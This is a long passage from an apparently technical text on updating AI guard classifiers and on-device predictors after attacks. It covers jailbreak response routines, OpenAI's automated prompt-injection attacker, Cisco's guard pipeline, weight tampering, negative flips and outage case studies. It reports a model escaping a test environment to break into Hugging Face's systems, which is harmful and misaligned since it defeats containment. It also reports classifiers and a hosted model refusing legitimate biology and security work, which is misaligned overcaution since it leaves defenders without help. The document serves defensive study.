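Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to read Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work that people do every day to find and repair software flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken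 with technical staff involved in the dispute and said Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert to have read the paper, acknowledged that other signatories had not. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what Amazon had found.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic and Moussouris described what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, while the NSA judged what a determined attacker might be able to do. Anthropic partly agrees with the NSA, since it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. If six companies had already reached Mythos 5's full abilities, the government would have been right about the severity. But the officials who made that claim were anonymous and gave no technical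 details, whereas Anthropic named the models it had compared. On the public evidence, the demonstrated bypass looks minor.

They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had been willing to act. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details of the problem. An operator can't correct a predictor for an attack that nobody has described to it, but it can still take the predictor offline.

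Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the change caused more false positives for programmers, as the warning implied. A classifier that sees only the request cannot easily distinguish a defender who wants to repair a flaw from an attacker who wants to find it.

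### Anthropic's routine for smaller corrections

Operators make most corrections without a government order. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes a routine for guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The guards protect models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

An update can begin when classifiers find signs of a jailbreak in past conversations. It can also begin when an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak, which can earn them between $1,500 and $26,000, or when contractors find jailbreaks being shared or sold on public forums and black markets.

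Anthropic then weighs how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what a response would cost, and how much the response would inconvenience legitimate users. It says that adjusting a classifier can often take 1 to 10 days, but designing a new defence may take weeks or months if an attack reveals a more fundamental weakness. These are estimates of what the company can do, so they are weaker evidence than a record of past response times.

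Whether ten days is fast enough depends on how long an attacker needs help. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to make such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a project takes 60 days and each jailbreak lasts 10, the attacker needs six jailbreaks in a row. Successful participants in the challenge averaged 50 hours, so six jailbreaks would take 300 hours of skilled work. But an attacker who can ask all the important questions in the first ten days needs only one jailbreak, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

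After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic extended this routine to cybersecurity. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies, for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cyber abilities. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. Without that team, a report sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, adding more than two and a half days to the exposure window. For the most severe jailbreaks, ranked on a scale it is drafting with other companies, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

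### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent, a language model that can use websites on the user's behalf. Attackers can target it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. The user is the victim but may never see the instructions, so OpenAI can't rely on users to report the attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

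OpenAI therefore attacks its own agent. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to train another model to write prompt injections that mislead the agent. According to ITPro, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks this model finds, giving priority to those that currently work. OpenAI says that a new class of attacks found by its internal automated testing prompted one such update. In that update, the company released a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

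This resembles training a fixed defence on simulated attacks, except that it continues after release and each round starts from the weaknesses of the version in use. If the automated attacker finds a weakness first, OpenAI can correct it before any user is harmed. But the automated attacker may miss methods that people would think of, so OpenAI still needs to detect real attacks. The number of attacks the automated attacker finds is also an uncertain measure of progress, since a fall could mean either that the agent has become more secure or that the attacker can't find the weaknesses that remain.

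### Fast rules and slow models at Cisco

Cisco sells guards that protect other companies' language-model applications. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the company updates them. An update can start before any customer has suffered an attack, because software searches new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability databases every night for attack methods. It gives each one a priority score:

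P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T stands for the priority of the attack technique, M for that of the models it affects, S for the credibility of the source, and E for how easy the attack is to carry out and how readily Cisco could detect it or generate examples. The score runs from 0 to 5, and a human analyst reviews anything above a set threshold. An attack with T = 5, M = 4 and E = 4 scores 4.7 if S = 5, but only 3.3 if S = 1. Swanda and colleagues rate unreviewed research papers as less credible, so a working attack that first appears in one may have to wait for an analyst.

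The analyst usually responds first by writing a pattern rule. Cisco writes these in YARA, a tool that malware researchers developed to recognise malicious files. Before release, software runs the new rule against every prompt in Cisco's database, and engineers check which verdicts change. They then test the rule together with the rest of the guard, which is quick because the system has stored the other components' results. Finally, they release the rule gradually to customers. A rule's effects are easier to predict than a retrained model's, so a rule needs less checking.

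Meanwhile, another program generates examples of the attack to train the guard's machine-learning models. Releasing a retrained model takes several days to weeks. Engineers first compare it with the current version on stored prompts and write rules to fix any systematic mistakes. They then run it in shadow mode, in which the new version produces verdicts but the old one still determines what is blocked. If the results are acceptable, Cisco moves customers over in stages.

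Cisco never alters a running version. It installs the new version beside the old one and then moves each customer's requests to it, so an update can't unexpectedly break a customer's software and engineers can reverse it at once. But customers who haven't moved still have the old weakness and depend on the pattern rule until they do. If a new version is ready on day 10 and a fifth of customers move on each of days 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the average customer gets the correction on day 14.

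Careful comparison also requires accurate labels. If the goal is a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test on 100,000 prompts labelled harmless should produce no more than 100 false alarms. But if 500 of those prompts are really attacks, a perfect guard would appear to raise 500 false alarms. Cisco combines the judgements of several language models, human reviewers and existing rules to reduce labelling errors. It can use customers' prompts only with their permission, and otherwise has to test new versions on synthetic or previously collected prompts.

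Swanda and colleagues say that use by business customers has validated the system, but they report no block rates, false-positive rates or response times for particular attacks. Their paper is useful evidence of how a company can organise fast and slow corrections, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks those corrections stop.

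## Updating predictors that run on users' devices

Cisco can give a customer a corrected guard by redirecting the customer's requests to it, but a company whose predictor runs on 100 million phones needs each phone to install the correction. Some phones are switched off, some are too old to install it, and some belong to people who have turned updates off. The premise that the correction reaches every copy therefore never quite holds for on-device predictors. An operator can still update most copies quickly and move some of the predictor's work to a server.

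### From signing to activation

The maker first signs the update, which means attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Each device checks this signature before installing the update, so attackers can't send out a fake update that lets their own attacks through unless they steal the key. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a safeguard that would help if a key were stolen, a public list of genuine releases of its Android apps. Google can add entries to the list, but nobody can remove them. If an app carries Google's signature but isn't on the list, Google did not mean to release it.

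The device then has to detect that an update exists. XProtect, the malware scanner built into Macs, uses pattern rules and checks for new ones once a day by default, according to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Security data updates in Sequoia and Tahoe* (2025) reported that Apple was updating those rules about once a week in September 2025. A new rule that just missed one release could therefore be delayed by about a week, far longer than the delay from the daily check.

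Downloading is slower when the predictor is a language model. Chrome uses a small one, Gemini Nano, to help detect scam websites. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version of the model only when the browser starts, so a browser left open for two weeks may go two weeks without checking. Chrome downloads each new version in full, because working out and applying the differences between such large files can be slow. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that the models take up about 4 GB and that a computer needs about 20 GB free to install them. A 4 GB download takes about 27 minutes at 20 megabits a second and nearly four and a half hours at 2 megabits a second.

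Chrome deletes its on-device model when free storage falls below a certain level, and does not automatically download it again. Users can also remove the model, after which it no longer updates, as Google told 9to5Google (2026). Small corrections may be easier to deliver, because Chrome checks every day for add-on files that adapt the model to a particular task. A maker could put a correction in such a file if a slight adjustment were enough.

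Installation takes time too. Microsoft advises that a computer needs at least two continuous hours online, and six hours in total after the release, to update Windows itself reliably (Redmondmag's *Windows Devices Need 2 Hours of Continuous Connectivity for Update Compliance* (2022)). A laptop used for only 45 minutes each evening reaches six hours in eight days but is never online for two hours in a row.

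Finally, the device has to start using the new version. Chrome can switch models without restarting, but many security updates require a restart. Apple delivers urgent fixes to ordinary software, such as the Safari browser, between full updates through a channel called Background Security Improvements. Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* explains that any fix involving the operating system requires a restart, that only the latest versions of the system can receive these fixes, and that users can remove them.

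Apple first used its Background Security Improvements channel publicly in March 2026. TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026) noted that probably only a small group of devices had the right version to receive the fix separately. Several readers with automatic installation turned on reported that nothing had happened. One iPhone installed the fix after two days and one iPad after almost a week, while another iPad still lacked it after 53 hours. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who follow Apple news closely and had chosen the fastest setting. Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* still listed only that release in August 2026.

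Administrators also delay updates. Many companies test updates before letting employees' computers install them, with good reason: a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines in 2024. Apple exempts its background fixes from the delay that administrators can set for full updates. But each fix works only on the latest minor version of the system, so a company that delays that version also delays the fix.

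More than 40% of Android devices, over a billion phones, no longer get critical security updates, according to Jungco (2026) in *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk*. New versions of Android also spread slowly. Android 16, the newest version at the time, ran on 7.5% of devices, and Android 15, the most common, ran on only 19.3%, according to heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*. Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026) found persistent problems with the speed and availability of updates in *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*.

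Makers can avoid part of this problem by updating the predictor separately from the operating system. According to Briefly's *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk*, Google still sends new malware signatures to phones running Android 7, which is badly outdated. The signatures may catch a malicious app, but they can't repair a system flaw that lets an attacker take over the phone and switch off the scanner.

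### How much exposure slow delivery causes

Suppose an operator releases a corrected predictor for 100 million devices, and half of the devices that are still outdated update every 3 days. After t days, the number still running the old version is

100 million × 2^(−t/3).

That leaves 50 million after 3 days, 25 million after 6, and 12.5 million after 9. It takes about 20 days for the number to fall to 1 million.

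To measure the total exposure, count one device-day for each day that one device runs the old predictor. Adding up the whole curve gives

100 million × 3 / ln 2 ≈ 433 million device-days,

or an average of 4.3 days per device. If the predictor were hosted and the operator took an hour to replace it, 100 million users would be exposed for one hour each. That is about 4.2 million user-days, roughly a hundredth as much.

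Hosting helps less when the operator is slow to notice the attack. If detection and retraining take 10 days, all 100 million users are exposed for those 10 days whether or not the predictor is hosted, which adds 1 billion user-days to both totals. Hosting then reduces exposure by only 30%, from 1,433 million to 1,004 million user-days, compared with about 80% if detection and retraining take one day.

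The calculation also assumes that every device eventually updates. Suppose instead that 5% never do, and the other 95 million follow the same curve, accumulating about 411 million device-days in total. The remaining 5 million pass that total after 82 days and continue to accumulate more. By then, speeding up delivery for everyone else would achieve little, and the operator would do better to find out why the last 5% aren't updating.

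Device-days measure the opportunity for attack rather than the harm done, which also depends on when attackers strike. An attacker may strike mostly in the first few hours, before anyone has updated, or may deliberately look for outdated devices months later.

### Searching for failures in private

Besides slow updates, a second problem is that anyone who buys the product gets a copy of the predictor to experiment on. Goodfellow points out that if a face-recognition system is on sale, attackers don't have to risk arrest by testing their patterned glasses at the gate. They can test the glasses offline on their own copy, and go to the gate only when they have found a combination of person and glasses that reliably fools the system.

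Searching offline is also fast. If a local malware model takes 10 milliseconds to judge a file, one computer can test 8.6 million files a day. Even if only one altered file in a million got through, the attacker could expect to find it in under three hours. The operator can't limit the number of attempts, close the attacker's account, or detect a series of similar queries, because it never receives the queries. The attacker can therefore find a working mistake before starting the repeated-mistake attack, and the operator may have no evidence of the attack until a customer is infected.

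Goodfellow hoped that updates could eventually remove this advantage. Even if an attacker knew everything about the predictor at one moment, that knowledge would soon be out of date if the predictor then changed in ways the attacker couldn't predict. Nobody had built such a defence when Goodfellow wrote, and it would have to meet several demanding conditions.

The updates would have to depend on something secret, because an attacker who has the old predictor, the training method and the new data can carry out the same update. They would also have to remove old mistakes, including ones the operator doesn't know about. If an attacker has collected 100 mistakes and each update fixes half of those that remain, about 3 are left after five updates. If each update fixes only a tenth, about 59 are left. Fixing half each time may be hard, because inputs that fool one model can often fool another,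 and two versions of the same predictor are usually more alike than two unrelated models. Changing the predictor more drastically might remove more mistakes, but Goodfellow expects a limit on how fast a model can change without getting worse on ordinary inputs.

The defense also works only if the attacker can't get the new version. The maker of an ordinary on-device product can't ensure this, because it sends the update to every user, including the attacker. Goodfellow's idea therefore works better for a hosted predictor that someone has stolen than for an antivirus program that anyone can install. The maker could give each device a slightly different predictor, so that an attack developed on one copy would sometimes fail on others, but it would then have to test many versions. Keeping part of the predictor on a server, where attackers can't copy it, is simpler.

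### Pairing a local model with a server

Microsoft's Defender divides the work between models on the device and larger models in the cloud. When the local models can't classify a file, Defender first sends only the file's metadata to the cloud, including its size, digital fingerprint and origin. The larger models often respond within milliseconds, according to Microsoft. If they can't classify the file, the cloud service can request the file itself and run it in isolation to see what it does. Defender can block the file from opening until the verdict arrives or let it open in the meantime. If it lets a malicious file open, some damage may occur before the verdict arrives.

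A correction to the cloud models protects every connected computer the next time it queries them about a file. Microsoft says computers can receive fixes this way within minutes, without waiting for the next update. An attacker who wants to test a new file against the whole system has to stay connected and reveal the file's properties to Microsoft. Disconnecting limits the attacker to testing against the local part, but that part is also the only protection for customers who disconnect or turn cloud protection off.

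Some attacks move too quickly for ordinary updates to help. Microsoft (2018) describes a malware campaign that tried to infect more than a thousand people within 30 minutes of its first attempt. An update that took three days to reach half of their computers would have been too late. Microsoft says Defender's local and cloud models protected all of these people, but it chose the example to advertise Defender, so the example is weak evidence of how often Defender succeeds.

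Google moved a similar check to its servers after attackers began to outpace its updates. Chrome used to compare each website's address with a list of dangerous sites stored on the device, which it refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes. By the time Google made the change, most dangerous sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024). Even if Google had listed such a site immediately, at most a third of devices would have refreshed their lists before it was gone. Chrome now checks unfamiliar sites through the server, and Google expected this to block 25% more phishing attempts, which use fake sites to steal passwords or other personal details (SiliconANGLE (2024)). If the server repeatedly fails to respond, Chrome temporarily returns to the stored list, so employees may get only the older protection if their company's firewall blocks the connection.

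A list on a server contains only sites that someone has already found, and a local model can help find new ones. In *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain that some sites show Google's automatic scanners a harmless page and show real visitors a scam. Chrome's local model, Gemini Nano, reads the page that the visitor sees and extracts signs of its purpose. Google's server combines those signs with other information and decides whether Chrome should show a warning. Google can correct the final decision on its server even if the local model is months old, but it can't recover signs that the model failed to extract.

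Microsoft's Edge browser has a local image model that recognises fake virus warnings and other full-screen scams. Users can report what it finds so that Microsoft can block the site for everyone. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes one scam that 30% of the people targeted had already seen before the first report arrived. When the same scam returned on a new site, improvements to the reporting system let Microsoft block it after it had reached 5%. This is a single case that Microsoft selected, and the improvement came from handling reports faster, not from updating the local model.

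Android combines local models with rules and server checks. Its live threat detection monitors how apps behave on the phone. If an app looks suspicious, the phone can send it to Google for review, and Google can then warn the user or disable the app (Google's *I/O 2024*, 2024). On Android 17, Google can also send out new rules for recognising harmful behaviour without waiting for a system update, but older versions lack this feature.

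The volume of new malware makes a server check valuable. Google reports that its scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the company's own store in 2025, or about 74,000 a day. Updates can't protect people who have switched the scanner off, however. Scammers have talked people into doing this during phone calls, so Android now prevents it until the call ends.

### What devices report back

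An operator of an on-device predictor sees only what the devices send, and makers limit this to protect their users. Android's scam detection, a strict example, uses a local model to detect signs of fraud during phone calls and warn the user. The phone neither stores the conversation nor shares it with Google, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. A similar feature for text messages sends Google nothing about their content unless the user reports a conversation, as Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains.

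| Predictor | What the device sends | What it withholds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | Metadata when the local verdict is unclear, and then some files | By default, files likely to contain personal data, unless the user agrees | Microsoft |
| Edge's scam sensor | An immediate alert about a suspicious page, if the user has turned this on | Screenshots, and all alerts from private browsing | Microsoft |
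| Chrome's scam detection | The local model's findings about a page, from users who chose Enhanced Protection | The same findings, from everyone else | Bawa and colleagues |
| Android's live threat detection | Sometimes the suspicious app | The behavioural data that the phone analyses | Google |
| Android's scam detection for messages | The sender's details and recent messages, if the user reports them | All other conversations | Google |
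| Android's scam detection for calls | Nothing from the conversation | Audio and transcripts | Google |
| XProtect on Macs | Information about malware caught by its behaviour, and a sample if the user agrees | Other files | Apple |

These limits are easier to justify for some kinds of data than for others. A malicious program is the same file on thousands of computers and usually reveals little about its victims, so Defender can send most programs automatically, whereas a phone call contains the victim's own words. Even metadata can be sensitive. Microsoft says that Defender's metadata contains no personal data and that file names are scrambled, but its examples include the device's geographical location.

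Some designs let a server answer a request without identifying the sender. When Chrome checks a website, it encrypts part of a scrambled version of the address and sends it to Google through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see which device sent the request but can't read it. Google reads the request without seeing which device it came from, so it can't link a person's requests into a browsing history. This protects users' privacy but prevents Google from using those requests to trace an attack across several visits by the same person.

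Withholding data makes it harder to correct the predictor. If Android's call detector misses a scam, Google receives no recording of it and may never learn of the mistake. Google has to learn about new scams from other sources, and says it has worked with banks to understand the scams their customers encounter. An operator may learn from banks that a new scam is spreading but still lack examples of its own predictor failing on it. The feature is also off by default, so users who never turn it on gain nothing from a correction. Google's figure of more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month covers all of Android's blocking and warnings, so it doesn't show how well this detector works.

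An on-device predictor can sometimes repair past damage once it receives a correction. When XProtect, the Mac's built-in antivirus software, receives new information, it can remove malware that it previously missed. Because the search runs on the Mac itself, the operator can rescan old data that it never collected, though the scan can't recover a password that the malware has already stolen.

### Models with downloadable weights

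Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a file that anyone can download. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts this with a hosted model, which its developer can update, restrict or withdraw. The developer of a hosted model can also see who uses it and for what. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run, change and share the model, and the developer can't recall it. Deleting the file from the original website stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies.

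Gemini Nano's weights are on users' computers too, but Google's browser manages the file and can replace or delete it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't replace or delete other people's copies. People can run the model on a computer that never connects to the internet, so the developer may receive no reports of misuse. They can also leave out any separate guard classifier the developer supplied and train the main model to stop refusing requests. Safety training has rarely withstood more than a small amount of such tampering.

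A corrected version still helps people who want one. A shop that uses a downloadable model in its customer-service chatbot has a good reason to install the new version, because it doesn't want strangers to jailbreak the chatbot. Since the shop hosts the predictor for its customers, it can protect all of them with a single replacement. But the shop first has to hear about the new version and test it, and the developer can't install it for the shop.

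Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version. Suppose 100,000 people have the model, 100 of them intend to misuse it, and 90% of all users switch to a safer version within a week. If the 100 are among those who don't switch, the update doesn't stop any of them. Phone users usually miss updates by accident, so the operator can reach more of them with smaller files or better defaults. Those measures don't help with people who keep the old version deliberately.

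The developer of a downloadable model therefore has to do most of its protective work before release. For example, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which makes the model less useful to attackers even after someone removes its safeguards. If the developer later finds dangerous material that it missed, it can correct the next model but not the copies people already have.

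## Testing an update, and the cost of haste

When an update goes to every copy of a predictor, so do its mistakes. Adaptive defence makes sense only if those mistakes do less damage than the attack would have done. An operator can test for them before release, but testing leaves users exposed to the attack for longer.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old predictor got right and the updated one gets wrong. Most updates fix some inputs and break others, so average scores can hide negative flips. Suppose a malware detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious test files, and its maker has to choose between two updates.

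| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Files the old version caught | 900 | 900 |
| Files only the new version catches | 60 | 32 |
| Files only the old version caught (negative flips) | 30 | 2 |
| Files the new version catches | 930 | 930 |

Both updates raise the detection rate from 90% to 93%, but update A misses 30 files that the old version caught, so those files can now infect customers.

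In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in image classifiers under attack. They took seven published classifiers, all trained to resist small changes to a picture, and treated replacing one with another as an update. A picture counted as a negative flip if an attack program found a change to it that fooled the new classifier but none that fooled the old one. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the 2,000 test pictures were negative flips.

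In one of these replacements, the share of pictures that the program could cause to be misclassified fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The drop was small because 7.2% of the pictures gained protection while 6.3% lost it.

To reduce negative flips, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new classifier on attacked pictures, using a training objective with three parts:

γ × (error) + α × (distance from the new classifier's original outputs) + β × (distance from the old classifier's outputs, where the old one was right)

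The three weights add up to 1. The α term stops fine-tuning from undoing the new classifier's improvements, and the β term preserves the old classifier's behaviour only where it was worth keeping.

The method helped only a little. When Angioni and colleagues tried it on ten replacements with many negative flips, it reduced the flips in seven and increased them in three, for an average reduction of 0.18 percentage points. An earlier method, designed to prevent flips on unaltered pictures, made matters much worse. In one replacement, it cut errors on ordinary pictures from 12.9% to 5.4%, so an operator who tested only on those pictures would have seen an improvement. But the share of pictures that the attack program could get misclassified rose from about 41% to 84%.

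The seven classifiers differed in design and training, so replacing one with another was probably a bigger change than most corrections. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) studied smaller changes by updating malware detectors repeatedly, each time with apps from another three months. They found that an update could make a detector miss 3% to 6% of malware that the previous version had caught. Antivirus products also use signatures, which still catch exact copies of old malware, but a slightly modified copy can get past both the signature and the updated detector.

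A penalty for changing correct answers roughly halved these flips, but sometimes substantially reduced detection. In a collection of apps from 2014 to 2018, the penalty reduced one detector's negative flips from 2.92% to 1.75%, but its overall detection rate fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. That trade-off is worthwhile only if attackers strongly prefer old malware.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

Forgetting is a drop in a predictor's average performance on old inputs after it learns new ones. Ghiani and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, it equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of inputs that the update fixes. Neither update in the table above causes forgetting, because each fixes more files than it breaks. Forgetting occurs because training on a new attack changes parameters that the predictor was using against old attacks.

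In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured how much an update can weaken a classifier against earlier attacks. They trained an image classifier against one kind of attack, then introduced three more, one at a time. Fine-tuning on the second attack alone cut the classifier's accuracy under the first from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on the third alone then cut its accuracy under the second from 54.5% to 11.17%. Each update was effective against the attack that prompted it, so an operator who tested only that attack would have missed these losses.

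One remedy is replay, which mixes earlier attacks into the training. Another is regularisation, which here penalises the classifier if an attack can move its outputs far from its outputs for the unaltered picture. The table shows the results after all four attacks had arrived.

| Training method | Correct under the second attack | Correct under all four attacks | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
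| Newest attack only | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with regularisation | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Replay, favouring attacks that still succeed | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| The same replay, with regularisation | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Replay, using the worst attack for each picture | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Leaving out the earlier attacks therefore saved no time, since the form of replay that needed the least computation was also the fastest method. Training from scratch on all four attacks took as long as 61 hours and raised the best result only to 37.4%. On two other image datasets, however, training from scratch did better than updating. Even the best method left most images vulnerable to at least one of the four attacks.

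Sangfor's guard classifier also relies on replay, and Ming and colleagues add a release rule based on F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false positives. The software releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the software generates new training data. In the remaining cases, it runs a second stage of training, which adds about eight hours.

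The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a guard could lose 4 points on the same threat in every round and still pass. At Sangfor, the guard's score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five updates. An operator could catch a gradual decline by also comparing each new version's score with the best score of any earlier version.

### False positives and the decision threshold

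The quickest way to stop more attacks is to lower the decision threshold, the score above which a guard classifier blocks an input. This change takes seconds and needs no retraining. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks, and its guard scores each from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
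| 30 | 50 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 stops 100 more attacks but blocks 9,000 more harmless requests. Lowering it again stops only 50 more attacks and blocks another 40,000 harmless requests. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, but retraining can reduce both by moving the scores of attacks and harmless requests further apart. Before Sangfor's guard was trained on role-play jailbreaks, it caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests in a test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut that 67% to under 2% without reducing detection.

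Updating a language model can also make a detector's threshold wrong, even if the threshold itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with another version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 10 million harmless requests a day would then have about 1.5 million false alarms a day instead of about 100,000.

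The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. The operator can easily fix it by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. But the operator has to know to retest a guard whenever the model it reads changes.

### What false positives cost biologists and security teams

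A precise correction can take much longer than a broad one. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every biology query at launch, and Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block and what to allow, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the rules to generate new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons. This work produced the August update, which cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

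Much of the improvement came from questions about health and education that had fallen within the safety margin. The classifier still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professionals can't yet use Fable 5 for biology research or drug development. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether some of the 85% improvement came from weaker protection rather than more accurate classification.

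A student may hardly notice when a biology question goes to a weaker model, but security teams can lose more, according to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an essay published by Cisco's Talos security group. When a model refuses to analyse malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps while an attacker is still inside the network.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The hosted language model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. Few companies could have switched so easily, and the switch delayed even Hugging Face's response, though Bianco doesn't say by how much.

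Bianco also points out that attackers can choose a downloadable model with fewer restrictions. If that model is nearly as capable, tightening the guard on a hosted model may slow defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for abilities that only the hosted model has.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of harm. Suppose security teams send 100,000 of a service's 10 million harmless requests, and the guard wrongly blocks 5% of theirs and 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then only about 0.1%. To find out how much an update harms users, an operator has to measure false positives separately for the groups most likely to suffer them.

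### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that many companies use. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a Falcon update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those that crashed ran critical services.

The update was detection content, not a retrained model. CrowdStrike ships Falcon's machine-learning models with full software releases, which it tests on its own computers and then with early adopters. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file came through a faster channel for rules that match suspicious patterns of behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists staged rollout for this channel among the changes the company planned.

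CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. A new type of rule had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months, for several reasons:

- All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
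- The first four sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, also had a wildcard there and worked normally.
- The program that checked new rules before release assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the last field, which made Falcon try to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule in March and relied on that test, the checking program and the earlier successes. It now tests every new set of rules.

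CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file, but people had to repair the crashed ones by hand. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes how they had to restart each machine in safe mode, a restricted way of running Windows, and delete the file. If the drive was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and the outage had left some organisations without easy access to their keys. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB drive, but someone still had to visit every machine. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

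A faulty model update would probably make the predictor give wrong verdicts rather than crash the computer, so the device could usually still download a replacement. But wrong verdicts are harder to notice than crashes on millions of computers.

The danger of sending an untested file to everyone at once does apply to updates for AI predictors. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The case also weakens the idea that pattern rules need much less testing than retrained models. An engineer can often predict which inputs a rule will match, but CrowdStrike's problem was in the software that read the rule.

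An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, was closer to a failed predictor update. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the model's features, and the company replaces it every few minutes to keep up with attackers. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a database change on 18 November 2025 filled this file with duplicates, taking it from about 60 features to more than the limit of 200. Newer servers failed and showed visitors error pages. Older servers gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people.

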